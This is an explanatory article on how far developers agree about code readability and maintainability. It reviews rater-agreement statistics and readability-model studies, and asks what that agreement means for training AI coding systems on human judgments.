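# Do expert developers agree on code quality well enough to train AI systems on their judgment?

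## What code quality means and how agreement about it is measured

AI coding systems are language models that write and change software. The companies that build them can check part of the output automatically by testing whether the code returns the right results. These tests don't measure whether another programmer could read the code next year and change it safely, so the companies rely on human judgment for that, in the form of code that people wrote, engineers' choices between two answers, and written descriptions of good work. This assumes that experienced developers approve of roughly the same things. If they don't, a model learns the standard of whoever supplied the judgments, or a blend of several standards, instead of one that developers share.

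Two versions of a small function are enough to show how competent people can differ. Each computes what a customer owes for an order.

```python
# Version A
def invoice_total(items, customer):
    # add up the items
    total = sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)
    # members get 10% off orders over 100
    if customer.is_member and total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    # delivery costs 5 on orders under 50
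    if total < 50:
        total = total + 5
    return total
```

```python
# Version B
def invoice_total(items, customer):
    total = subtotal(items)
    total = apply_member_discount(total, customer)
    return add_delivery(total)

def subtotal(items):
    return sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)

def apply_member_discount(total, customer):
    if customer.is_member and total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
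    return total

def add_delivery(total):
    if total < 50:
        return total + 5
    return total
```

Both versions return the same total for every order. One developer prefers version A because all the rules are in one place and can be read from top to bottom. Another prefers version B because descriptive names replace the comments and each rule can have its own test. The second opinion came up in interviews that Börstler, Bennin and colleagues (2023) held with 34 professional developers, programming teachers and students for *Developers talking about code quality*. The interviewers asked participants to bring code, and a German developer with four years' experience brought a 45-line parsing function. He thought comments could not fix it and wanted to break it into smaller pieces with meaningful names. A developer who prefers version A would reply that readers of version B have to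 look through four functions to find rules that were previously in one.

### Correctness, readability and maintainability

The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides software product quality into nine characteristics. One of them includes functional correctness, the capability to "provide accurate results when used by intended users". Tests measure correctness only for the cases their writers thought of.

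Correct code can still be poor. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and treated correctness separately from maintainability, efficiency and security. One experiment in that literature, on programming tasks in C#, found almost no correlation between correctness and structural quality (0.075, where 1 is perfect). Correctness also no longer distinguishes the best models. According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real repair tasks graded by tests. Engineers can measure efficiency with a profiler and probe security with attacks. When people argue about code quality, they usually mean the remaining property, maintainability, which is how easily other people can read, change and extend the code.

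*Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) defines readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". Under this definition, two people can rate the same function differently without either making a measurement error. Readable code can also be hard to understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* gives the example of a call named getCookie(url). Anyone can see that it returns a cookie, but a developer who does not know the library behind it may miss some of the consequences.

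Maintainability is the ease with which people can correct or change code later. The definition from arc42, a project that publishes software architecture templates, requires that "the intended maintainers" be able to modify the product effectively and efficiently. The same code may therefore be much less maintainable for a team that inherits it than for the team that wrote it. The reference page *Maintainability* divides maintainability into parts such as modularity (a change to one component has little effect on the others) and analysability (how well someone can work out what a planned change will affect). Unlike a readability rating, which reports an impression, a maintainability rating is closer to a forecast, and later work on the code can confirm or refute it.

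Developers agree on the vocabulary of code quality. When Börstler and colleagues asked 34 interviewees to define it, 28 mentioned readability and 22 mentioned structure, and these ranked first and second regardless of the interviewees' experience. This is weak evidence of a common standard, because defenders of version A and version B would both appeal to readability. Börstler and colleagues conclude that some of the properties developers care about most lack clear definitions.

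### How a judgment becomes a training target

A training target is the example, judgment or score that a model is trained to match or maximise. Human opinion about code can become a training target in three main ways.

Imitation is the oldest method. Trainers take code that people have written and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the same code in the same situation. GitHub Copilot's suggestions in the editor use a version of this method. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that predicts the edit a developer is most likely to make next. Imitation captures what developers did given their deadlines and habits at the time, which may differ from what they would approve of on reflection. It also hides disagreement, because the training data may contain version A in one project and version B in another, with no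 sign that either developer would have objected to the other's code.

Trainers can instead ask people to choose between two outputs. They use these choices to train a reward model that tends to score the preferred output higher, then use its scores to train the coding model. Comparisons based on quality are scarcer than those based on correctness. *Themis* (2026) assembled a benchmark for reward models that covers correctness, readability, maintainability, speed, memory use and security in eight programming languages. It found that existing collections of paired code had little data for most combinations of language and criterion, especially for criteria other than correctness.

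The remaining route is a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's work, scores the work against the list, and the total becomes the reward. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, used rubrics with about 26 items per task for web pages (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). It also found that good rubrics increased agreement between human annotators, who without them tended to favour pages that looked impressive but did not work. A rubric may help people notice the same facts, or it may lead them to apply the rubric writer's priorities, and higher agreement alone does not show which. Some rubric writers try to exclude vaguer opinions. For example, the instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) rule out criteria such as "best practice" unless the rubric defines the concrete evidence for them.

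Trainers usually combine these routes with tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends that they base the reward on running the code wherever they can and reserve preferences for secondary goals, ideally among solutions that already run correctly. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) follows that pattern. It ranks the solutions that passed the tests and shifts reward from the worse ones to the better ones without changing the total. Versions A and B would both reach that ranking step, which would need some basis for placing one above the other.

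An early public example of the ambition to train AI on developers' judgment is codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model for software work. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (May 2025) says the model was trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". A PR, or pull request, is a change to a program, also called a patch, that its author submits for review. OpenAI did not say there whose preferences it had used, how it had collected them or how often the reviewers agreed. Four months later, in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it advertised a successor as producing higher-quality code without long instructions on style. This is convenient, but it leaves more to the model's default preferences. For *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, OpenAI published a prompt from one coding evaluation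 that told the model the goal was "clean, mergeable code". The prompt shows what OpenAI wanted from the model at the time of use, but not how it trained the model to recognise such code.

The Qwen Team's June 2026 account is the fullest recent counterpart. The team collected conversations between senior engineers at its own company and a coding assistant during their daily work, and used a language model to label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. Of the rejections, 56.6% concerned faulty execution and 21.1% a misunderstood request, so at most about 22% could be objections to style or design. The model also labelled whether each criticism was fair, which depends on the model's standard as well as the engineer's.

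### Agreement between raters

A rater is anyone who scores, labels or votes on code. The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is raw agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same answer. It is often misleadingly high, because raters who both favor one answer will often agree by chance.

Take two reviewers who look at the same 100 patches. Each accepts 80, and they agree on 74.

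| | Reviewer 2 accepts | Reviewer 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 accepts | 67 | 13 |
| Reviewer 1 rejects | 13 | 7 |

If the two had decided independently of each other, both would have accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the patches and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers used:

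κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Here 0.19 is a fairer description than 74%, as the table shows. Of the 20 patches that the first reviewer rejected, the second rejected only 7, and chance would have produced 4. A model trained on these two reviewers' judgments would get a fairly weak signal about what makes a patch unacceptable.

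The gap between raw agreement and kappa varies a good deal. Kadam had an engineer repeat some of the decisions a language model had made when selecting studies for the review. The engineer and the model agreed on 80.1% of the decisions about whether to include a study after reading its full text, and kappa was 0.69. Raw agreement was only six points higher than for the two reviewers above, but kappa was more than three times as high because the agreement expected by chance was much lower (about 36%, working back from the formula). Kappa values from studies with very different acceptance rates are hard to compare for the same reason.

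Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Börstler and colleagues used alpha to check their own sorting of 86 statements from the interviews, each of which linked a cause ("functions that are too big") to an effect ("less understandability"). Three of them sorted the statements independently. They agreed well on the effects (alpha 0.848) but only moderately on the causes (0.434), even though they were reading the same statements. A single figure for expert agreement therefore means little without the question the experts were answering.

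When raters score code from 1 to 5, they can agree on the order without agreeing on the scores. If one rater gives three functions 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, kappa is slightly negative even though they rank the functions identically. Buse and Weimer argued that for readability the order matters more than the number when nobody has told the raters what a 4 means. One remedy is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores. Another is rank correlation. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties a τ of 0.4 means that they agree on which of two functions is better 70% of the time. This pairwise agreement is the most relevant measure for a reward model, because its training data consist of such choices.

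### Quality, severity, taste and noise

None of these statistics explains why two raters differ. For that it helps to think of a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + shared quality + severity + taste + noise

Shared quality is the part of a function's score that raters agree on. Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything high or low. It cancels out when the rater compares two functions, but it matters when a reviewer has to accept or reject one. Taste is a rater's stable preference for certain kinds of working code, such as preferring version B to version A. Noise is the part of a score that would change if the same person judged the same code again, for example because they were tired or distracted.

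Psychologists who study beauty have long used this division. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 faces twice, a week apart. Among those who rated by their own taste, the paintings accounted for 15.9% of the variation in scores, severity for 13.2%, private taste for 46.5% and error for 22.6%. For faces, the shared part was larger, at 44.7%, and private taste was smaller, at 25.7%. The method also applies to code, although these percentages do not. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* mentions research on individual preferences in technical writing and peer review, which are closer to programming.

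The second session is the essential part of the design. After one session, all a researcher can see is that a rater gave a painting two points more than its average and her own severity would predict. Those two points may be taste or noise or some of each, and recruiting a further thousand raters does not help, because each of them brings another single number with the same ambiguity. If the same rater returns and gives the two extra points again, taste is the likelier explanation. (The interval has to be long enough that she is not just remembering her earlier answer.)

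Self-consistency therefore sets a practical limit on how much people can be expected to agree with one another. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters judging how masculine or feminine a face looked had an average correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with one another's, which leaves little room for differences in taste. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. If noise is independent from one session to the next, dividing the correlation between raters by their correlation with themselves gives the shared part of their stable judgments, which is about 91% for masculinity or femininity and 60% for dominance. If a study of code reported only a correlation of 0.37 between developers, readers could not tell whether the developers had different standards or were inconsistent.

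Leder and colleagues also asked half of their participants to set aside their own taste and rate as other people would. Private taste fell from 74% to 68% of combined private and shared taste for paintings, and from 36% to 27% for faces. Asking developers to judge by their team's standard may have a similarly limited effect, especially where no common standard exists.

### Averaging many raters

The usual answer to unreliable raters is to hire more of them and average. Let r be the average correlation between two individual raters. The reliability of the average of k raters, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another such panel, is then

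reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula, and it follows from the sum above. The correlation r is the variance of shared quality divided by the combined variance of shared quality, taste and noise. Averaging over k raters divides the taste and noise variances by k and leaves the variance of shared quality unchanged. One rater's expected correlation with the average of a very large panel is √r.

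| Correlation between two raters | Panel of 5 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 50 | One rater with a very large panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Both formulas assume that the raters are a random sample from one population, judge the same items independently, have a similar spread of scores, and correlate about equally well with one another. Under these conditions, a panel can be highly reliable even if its members hardly agree. For example, pairs of raters of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, but the average over each group of some 47 women had a reliability of 0.92, as the formula predicts. This reliability is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of panel consistency unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Leder and colleagues warn against reading such a figure as agreement.

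The last column shows how closely a model that gives everyone the same answer can match a typical developer. With r at 0.2, even a model that predicted the panel average perfectly would correlate at only 0.45 with a typical developer's scores, and training it on more data from the same population would not raise that figure. The column also helps in comparing studies, because some correlate each rater with the group average and others correlate raters with each other. A correlation of 0.6 with the average of a large group corresponds to only 0.36 between two individuals.

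Averaging over tasks has a similar effect. The Qwen Team's rubric judge ranked eight models much as human annotators did (Spearman correlation of 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with them on 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual head-to-head comparisons.

Whether a large panel solves the problem depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose that 60 of 100 developers choose version B. It may be that 60 of them always prefer it and 40 never do, or that all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks version B with a probability of 60%. One round of voting can't distinguish these cases, but a second could, because developers with fixed tastes would all repeat their choice, while the indifferent ones would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If developers are nearly indifferent, more votes would show that everyone slightly favors version B, and a model that always writes it would do little harm.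 But 40% of developers would still rather have version A if their tastes are fixed, however precisely the votes measure the split.

Developers who fall into two camps also break the assumption that any two raters correlate about equally well, and the average correlation can hide this. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people's ratings of the beauty of photographs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.40, and averages over half the sample were extremely reliable (0.976), yet some pairs of raters had negative correlations. The formulas count the average opinion of the raters' population as shared quality, including any leaning of its majority. Engineers at a single company, like those who supplied the Qwen Team's feedback, may share house conventions, which would enter the average as if they were quality.

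## Students rating short pieces of Java for readability

In autumn 2008, at the University of Virginia, Buse and Weimer ran the first large test of whether programmers agree about readability. They recruited 120 students from computer science courses: 17 first-years, 63 second-years, 30 in their third or fourth year and 10 graduate students. Each student scored the same 100 pieces of Java code, in the same order, from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable), which produced 12,000 ratings.

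The snippets came from five open-source projects. Each contained exactly three simple statements, such as assignments or function calls, plus any comments, blank lines and loop or condition headers around them. Snippets averaged 7.7 lines, and none spanned two functions. Buse and Weimer wanted students to react to low-level details, so they removed as much context as they could.

Buse and Weimer also deliberately left readability undefined. A help link told the students only that it meant their own judgment of how easy the code was to understand. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering research, later complained in *Readability* (Shape of Code, 2021) that the term is a "meaningless marketing term" and that the student studies gave raters no guidance. But the lack of guidance is an advantage for finding out whether programmers already share a standard. Buse and Weimer thought a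 list of factors to consider might have raised agreement considerably, but some of that agreement would have come from the list.

### Agreement with the average and with each other

Buse and Weimer averaged the students' scores for each snippet and compared each student's scores with those averages. They also built a statistical model of readability and compared its output with the same averages.

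| Agreement with the panel | Average over students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Pearson's r | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The two kappas use the panel's most common score instead of its average. The students often chose different scores, which lowers kappa, but they put the snippets in moderately similar orders. Ties aside, a τ of 0.44 means a typical student and the panel agreed on the order of roughly 72% of snippet pairs. Buse and Weimer concluded that people agree significantly on what readable code looks like, "but not to an overwhelming extent".

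All these figures compare one person with a crowd. Jones used the same ratings to compare individuals with each other in *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* (Shape of Code, 2012). He calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of students within a year group and averaged the results. The table gives the midpoints of his ranges, and the last column is calculated from them using the Spearman–Brown formula.

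| Year group | Students | Mean correlation between two students | Expected reliability of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Second | 65 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Third and fourth | 31 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

The released data cover 121 students, and Jones left out the eight postgraduates. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.33 or 0.34 means that two second-years would agree on which of two snippets is more readable only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Krippendorff's alpha was lower than the correlation because it also counts differences in how harshly students score. It was 0.12 to 0.15 for first-years and 0.32 to 0.34 for third- and fourth-years. Even when Jones kept only the snippets with fairly similar scores, the correlation between two third- or fourth-years rose only to about 0.5.

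Jones's figures describe about the same amount of agreement as Buse and Weimer's, though they look much worse. If two raters correlate at r = 0.33, one rater should correlate with the average of a large panel at √0.33 ≈ 0.57, close to the 0.55 that Buse and Weimer reported. More than half of the raters were second-year students.

The same r shows how many students it takes to get a dependable average. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for the number of raters k needed to reach a reliability R gives

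k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) = (0.8 × 0.67) / (0.33 × 0.2) ≈ 8.1

Eight students would therefore fall just short of a reliability of 0.8, and nine would exceed it. First-years would need a panel of 16 to reach 0.8, and third- and fourth-years a panel of seven. With r = 0.33, reaching 0.9 takes 19 students. By this measure, 120 students were far more than enough to estimate the average opinion of students like them reliably.

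Jones also combined the rankings within each year group and compared the groups. The second-years' combined ranking correlated with that of the third- and fourth-years at a Kendall's τ of 0.82, while the two comparisons involving first-years gave 0.63 and 0.66. Most of this gap could come from the size and consistency of the groups rather than from first-years having a somewhat different idea of readability. Even if two groups share the same underlying order, differences between individuals keep their averages from correlating perfectly. The expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities, which for the two older groups is √(0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 0.96. The observed τ of 0.82 also corresponds to 0.96 on the usual conversion for normally distributed scores. For the comparisons with first-years, the expected correlations are 0.88 to 0.89 and the observed ones,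 converted the same way, are 0.84 to 0.86. The year groups thus seem to have had nearly the same average opinion, with individual first-years straying further from it.

It is less clear that experience made the students agree more. Agreement was higher among students in later years of the course, as Jones had predicted, but he was comparing different students at one point in time. The same pattern would appear if students with unusual judgments tended to drop out. The trend also did not extend to Buse and Weimer's ten graduate students, who agreed with each other less than the third- and fourth-years did, perhaps because their backgrounds were more varied.

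It is also unclear from the data how much of the disagreement was taste, because no student rated the same snippet twice, which would have directly measured how consistent each one was.

### What the model learned

Buse and Weimer's model represents a snippet as 25 numbers, each an average per line or a maximum. They cover things like line length, indentation, comments, blank lines, parentheses and identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on). None of them depends on what the code does or whether its names are accurate.

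The panel averages formed two clusters, so Buse and Weimer divided the snippets at a score of 3.14 into "more readable" and "less readable". They trained several standard classifiers on nine tenths of the snippets and tested them on the remaining tenth, rotating until every snippet had been tested. The best classifiers put 75% to 80% of snippets in the right class, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the metric is "80% effective". That figure measures agreement with a two-way label derived from 120 people's scores, so the model would not necessarily agree with a particular developer 80% of the time.

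The number of identifiers per line was the most powerful single feature, and line length was 96% as powerful. Both lowered the score, while blank lines raised it. Comments had only a third of the top feature's power, possibly because programmers tend to comment code that is already hard to read. The average length of identifiers had essentially no power. This counts somewhat against the common advice to use long, descriptive names, but the feature measures only length, not whether a name is descriptive.

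The paper's other main result is that the model is "better than a human on average" at predicting readability judgments. Buse and Weimer scored each snippet by a classifier's estimated probability that it was "more readable", and these scores correlated with the panel average at 0.71, against 0.55 for the average student. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. With r at 0.33, even a student who perceived perfectly whatever the raters have in common would correlate with the panel average at only about 0.57, because her scores would still include her own taste and some noise. The model has an advantage because averaging had removed most of the taste and noise from the ratings before it was trained. It can also give finely graded scores, while the students had only five to choose from.

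A correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the panel's ranking unexplained (0.71² ≈ 0.50). By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two students' scores would do about as well, at 0.70. If the model's errors are unrelated to individual tastes, its scores should correlate with a randomly chosen student's at about 0.71 × 0.57 ≈ 0.41, compared with 0.33 for another student's scores and 0.57 for a perfect copy of the panel average. So the model predicts a student's ratings slightly better than another student's ratings do, although a student, unlike the model, could notice that a comment contradicts the code.

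Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, doubted that 100 snippets could support 25 features. They also found that several of the features, which Buse and Weimer had chosen to be independent of a snippet's size, were correlated with it. Their replacement uses three quantities: the number of lines, the entropy of the characters (how evenly the snippet uses different ones) and Halstead's volume V, which is the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The probability that a snippet is "more readable" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

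z = 8.87 − 0.033 V + 0.40 Lines − 1.5 Entropy

These three features predicted the students' labels better than the original 25, averaged over ten types of classifier. The formula shows that the students, on average, preferred code with few symbols spread over more lines. Spreading the same symbols over one more line adds 0.40 to z, which raises the odds of a "more readable" verdict by about half. This offsets 12 units of volume, or two to three extra symbols in a typical snippet.

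That may be a fair description of the snippets they saw, but it would make a poor training target, because training on the formula would reward a coding model for adding line breaks. Buse and Weimer gave much the same warning about their own model, noting that people would not find code more readable if it had five blank lines after every line.

### Longer code and the meaning of words

Buse and Weimer's model did not transfer well to other code. For *A General Software Readability Model*, Dorn recruited 5,468 people through an online programming course and Reddit, about 1,800 of whom had industry experience. They rated 360 samples of roughly 10, 30 or 50 lines in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. The model's scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the average ratings. Two thirds of raters called one Python sample readable, but the model gave its neat,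 similarly shaped functions 0%, the lowest possible score. The model gave 94% to a CUDA sample that was mostly commented-out code, though two thirds of raters had called it unreadable.

Dorn added features for visual regularity, the alignment of symbols in columns, the areas that syntax highlighting would color and the share of identifiers containing English words. His model reached 0.72. When he refitted Buse and Weimer's kind of features to the ratings from his own study, they came within 5% of his model overall but fell 16% to 26% behind on individual languages. The features carried over to the new ratings better than the weights learned from the Virginia students did.

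Dorn's raters agreed with each other only slightly less than the Virginia students did. Their ratings correlated with the group average at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.55 in Virginia. A correlation of 0.51 with the average implies about 0.26 between two individual raters. The lower figure could have several causes, because the raters, the languages and the length of the code all differed, and none of Dorn's raters rated more than 20 samples. But the result doesn't suggest that the Virginia students disagreed only because their snippets were so short.

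Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017) looked at vocabulary in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*. Their measures included how far the words in the comments of a method (a function that belongs to a class) overlap with those in its identifiers, how many identifier words appear in a dictionary and how easy the comments are to read as English. They tested these text features on 660 snippets, made up of Buse and Weimer's 100, Dorn's 360 and 200 new Java methods. The task was again to predict whether a snippet's average rating fell above or below a cut-off.

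| Features | Accuracy over all 660 snippets |
|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer's | 77.1% |
| Text features only | 77.0% |
| All earlier features combined | 79.9% |
| All earlier features plus text | 84.4% |

Text features alone classified the snippets as well as Buse and Weimer's layout and symbol counts did, but the two sets of features led to different mistakes. Of the snippets that at least one set classified correctly, 15% were correct only with text features and 17% only with Buse and Weimer's. People's shared sense of readability is therefore related to words as well as layout.

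The size of the improvement is less certain. In the first version of this work, *Improving Code Readability Models with Textual Features*, the combined model scored 79% on Buse and Weimer's snippets, slightly below the 81% achieved with Buse and Weimer's own features. Scalabrino and colleagues suggested that the snippets were too short to contain large comments and that few were complete enough to analyze as code. A year later, after they added two more features and searched more thoroughly for the best combination, the model scored 87%, a difference of eight snippets in a set of 100.

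Only nine of the 30 students invited to rate the 200 new methods finished. Scalabrino and colleagues describe the nine students' agreement as high, citing a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, and give 0.96 for Buse and Weimer's students. Alpha describes the panel as a whole, so neither value is a safe guide to how well two students agreed. Both values are also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. To reach 0.98, nine raters would need an average correlation of about 0.84 with each other, far above anything Jones found. For 120 raters, 0.96 would require only 0.17, about half of what he found.

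### Readability scores and defects

A model of people's average readability ratings also helped predict likely faults in code, which suggests that readability is not only a matter of taste. Buse and Weimer ran their model on 15 Java programs with over two million lines in total and compared its scores with the output of FindBugs, a tool that flags likely mistakes. In a sample where half the functions had warnings, 90% of those the model classed as less readable had one. But the model classed only 48% of the functions with warnings as less readable. Results were similar when they used it to predict which functions programmers would change in the next release and which ones they had last changed while fixing a bug.

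Others have also found that less readable methods are more likely to have warnings. In Dorn's ten Java projects, methods with low readability scores were on average 2.2 times as likely to have a warning, although two projects showed the reverse. Scalabrino and colleagues repeated the test on 20 programs. Given one method with a warning and one without, Buse and Weimer's model rated the one with the warning less readable about 72% of the time, and the model with text features did so 77% of the time.

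Length may account for part of this. Long methods have more room for mistakes, and when Posnett and colleagues applied a version of Buse and Weimer's model to whole functions, it classed everything over about 200 lines as less readable. The one category of warning that Scalabrino and colleagues could not predict, at 47%, occurs mostly in very short methods. However, Buse and Weimer found that their score was only weakly related to a standard measure of complexity, even though that measure rises strongly with length. Comparing methods of equal length would be a better test. If the association held, it would suggest that the students' average opinion captured something useful about code, but it would not be evidence about the opinions on which they differed, because averaging removed those.

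### Students, snippets and missing context

Everyone who rated Buse and Weimer's snippets was studying at the same university, and most were in their first two years. If their teachers had taught them all the same preferences, those preferences would look like agreement about quality. The students also saw the snippets in the same order, which could have increased agreement because a plain snippet would have looked better to everyone after an ugly one. Buse and Weimer found that the variation in scores did not rise or fall as the students worked through the set, but this does not rule out such contrast effects.

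Experience may also change what people look for. Dorn fitted separate models to different groups and found that line length mattered most both to people with at least five years in industry and to those with little experience outside school. Whitespace also played a significant part in the experienced group's ratings but not in the other group's, which depended more on operators and numbers in the code.

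*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared students with professionals more directly. Five experienced engineers ranked eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand, and 44 students rated the difficulty of the same methods. The students' average ratings correlated with the engineers' combined ranking at a Kendall's τ of 0.50 or 0.64, depending on how the question was worded, so the two groups agreed on the order of roughly 75% to 82% of pairs. Before seeing each other's reasons, the engineers themselves were not unanimous on the order of 13 of the 28 possible pairs. Eight methods are too few to show much about how students and professionals generally differ, but the students' average ratings were clearly an imperfect substitute for the engineers' ranking.

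The small size of the snippets limits the findings more than the choice of raters does. Many arguments about code quality are about how to divide a program into parts, as with versions A and B of the invoice code. Raters who see only three statements from inside a single function cannot judge how the program is divided, whether a name matches the conventions of the rest of the project, or whether the same logic already exists in another file.

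## Working developers judging readability, and whether they agree with themselves

Most of the raters in the studies above were students, so inexperience could explain some of their disagreement. Researchers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, had working Java developers rate code instead. The researchers found little agreement in one study and a good deal in the next, although the code came from the same set.

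### Two JetBrains studies

For the larger study, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2023), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo write Java solutions to puzzles from the website Code Golf. They kept 120 solutions that ran and were no longer than 50 lines. They wanted to know whether existing readability models matched developers' views, because trainers could then use those models to steer a language model without collecting new ratings.

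They also tried to give raters a common idea of readability. In interviews, 15 developers looked at three snippets at a time and explained how two were alike and the third was different. The researchers grouped the resulting 123 contrasts into 12 aspects, such as nesting, naming, length and whether the goal of the code is clear. Then, in a survey, 390 programmers, 142 of whom had more than ten years' experience, scored randomly assigned snippets on all 12 aspects and said whether each snippet was readable.

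The smaller study, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024), used the same 12 aspects with ten developers from JetBrains itself.

| | Survey | Ten-developer study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 390 Java programmers from many companies | 10 Java developers at JetBrains |
| Code | 120 AI-written snippets | 30 snippets from the same set |
| Workload | About 7 snippets each | All 30 snippets |
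| Readability question | Yes or no | Five-point scale |
| Statistic | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
| Result | 0.14 | 0.78 |

In the survey, alpha was 0.04 among self-described beginners and their nearest equivalents, 0.10 in the intermediate group and 0.16 in the advanced group. The beginners' figure is imprecise because 36 people rating seven snippets each supply only about two ratings per snippet. Even the advanced developers agreed only slightly more than chance. Agreement was this low even with the list of aspects, a kind of guidance that Buse and Weimer had thought might raise it considerably. The survey had no group without the list for comparison, but if the list did help, agreement without it would have been even lower.

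A clear majority called 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, and the researchers dropped the other 11. They compared these verdicts with four readability models using the Matthews correlation, a correlation measure for yes/no labels. The model by Scalabrino and colleagues, which takes account of vocabulary, reached 0.33. Dorn's model, Posnett and colleagues' formula and a neural network trained on the older datasets all scored between −0.04 and 0.03. The formula called 118 of the 120 snippets readable, which is unsurprising because it rewards extra lines and was fitted to snippets averaging under eight lines. With only 16 unreadable snippets, a few different verdicts would change these correlations noticeably, but the results give trainers little reason to use the older models as a training target.

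### Why the two results differ

An intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the snippets. Researchers can calculate it for a single rater's scores or for the average of the whole panel, and Sergeyuk and colleagues do not specify which they used. This matters a great deal. If 0.78 describes the average of ten developers, the Spearman–Brown formula run backwards gives the correlation between two of them:

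r = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.78 / (10 − 9 × 0.78) ≈ 0.26

If 0.78 is the figure for single raters, two JetBrains developers agree on readability about as well as two people agree on how masculine or feminine a face looks, and more than twice as well as the Virginia students did.

The panel reading is more plausible because 0.26 is close to the other estimates of the correlation between individuals, which are about 0.26 for Dorn's thousands of raters and about 0.33 for the Virginia students. The survey also fits this reading. It collected about 23 answers per snippet, and with an alpha of 0.14, their average has a reliability of 23 × 0.14 / (1 + 22 × 0.14) ≈ 0.79. If this reading is right, the two studies produced almost equally reliable averages, and the apparent contradiction comes from comparing a figure for individuals with a figure for a panel.

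The yes/no question could explain the remaining gap between 0.14 and 0.26, because it doesn't distinguish a barely readable snippet from an excellent one. If two developers' impressions are normally distributed and correlate at 0.26, and both answer "readable" 80% of the time, their answers will correlate at only about 0.14. With an even split, the figure would be about 0.17. The share of "readable" answers is unknown, but a majority called 78% of the snippets readable, so 80% is a reasonable guess.

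Sergeyuk and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the ten developers had worked on a shared codebase and had similar views on conventions. They suggest that a model may only be able to match developers' idea of readability within one company or a like-minded group. Similar experience can't explain the ten developers' agreement, since two had only one or two years and four had more than ten. A common employer may have helped, but company conventions had little to apply to because the snippets were standalone puzzle solutions. A group of ten developers from ten companies, rating the same 30 snippets on the same scale, would have provided the missing comparison.

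They also suspect that gaps in the survey data lowered alpha. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, but a developer who rates only seven snippets and calls most of them unreadable may be strict or may have been given poor code. Alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement, while some versions of the intraclass correlation exclude them. The choice of snippets could also matter, because people agree more easily about a varied set of code than about a uniform one.

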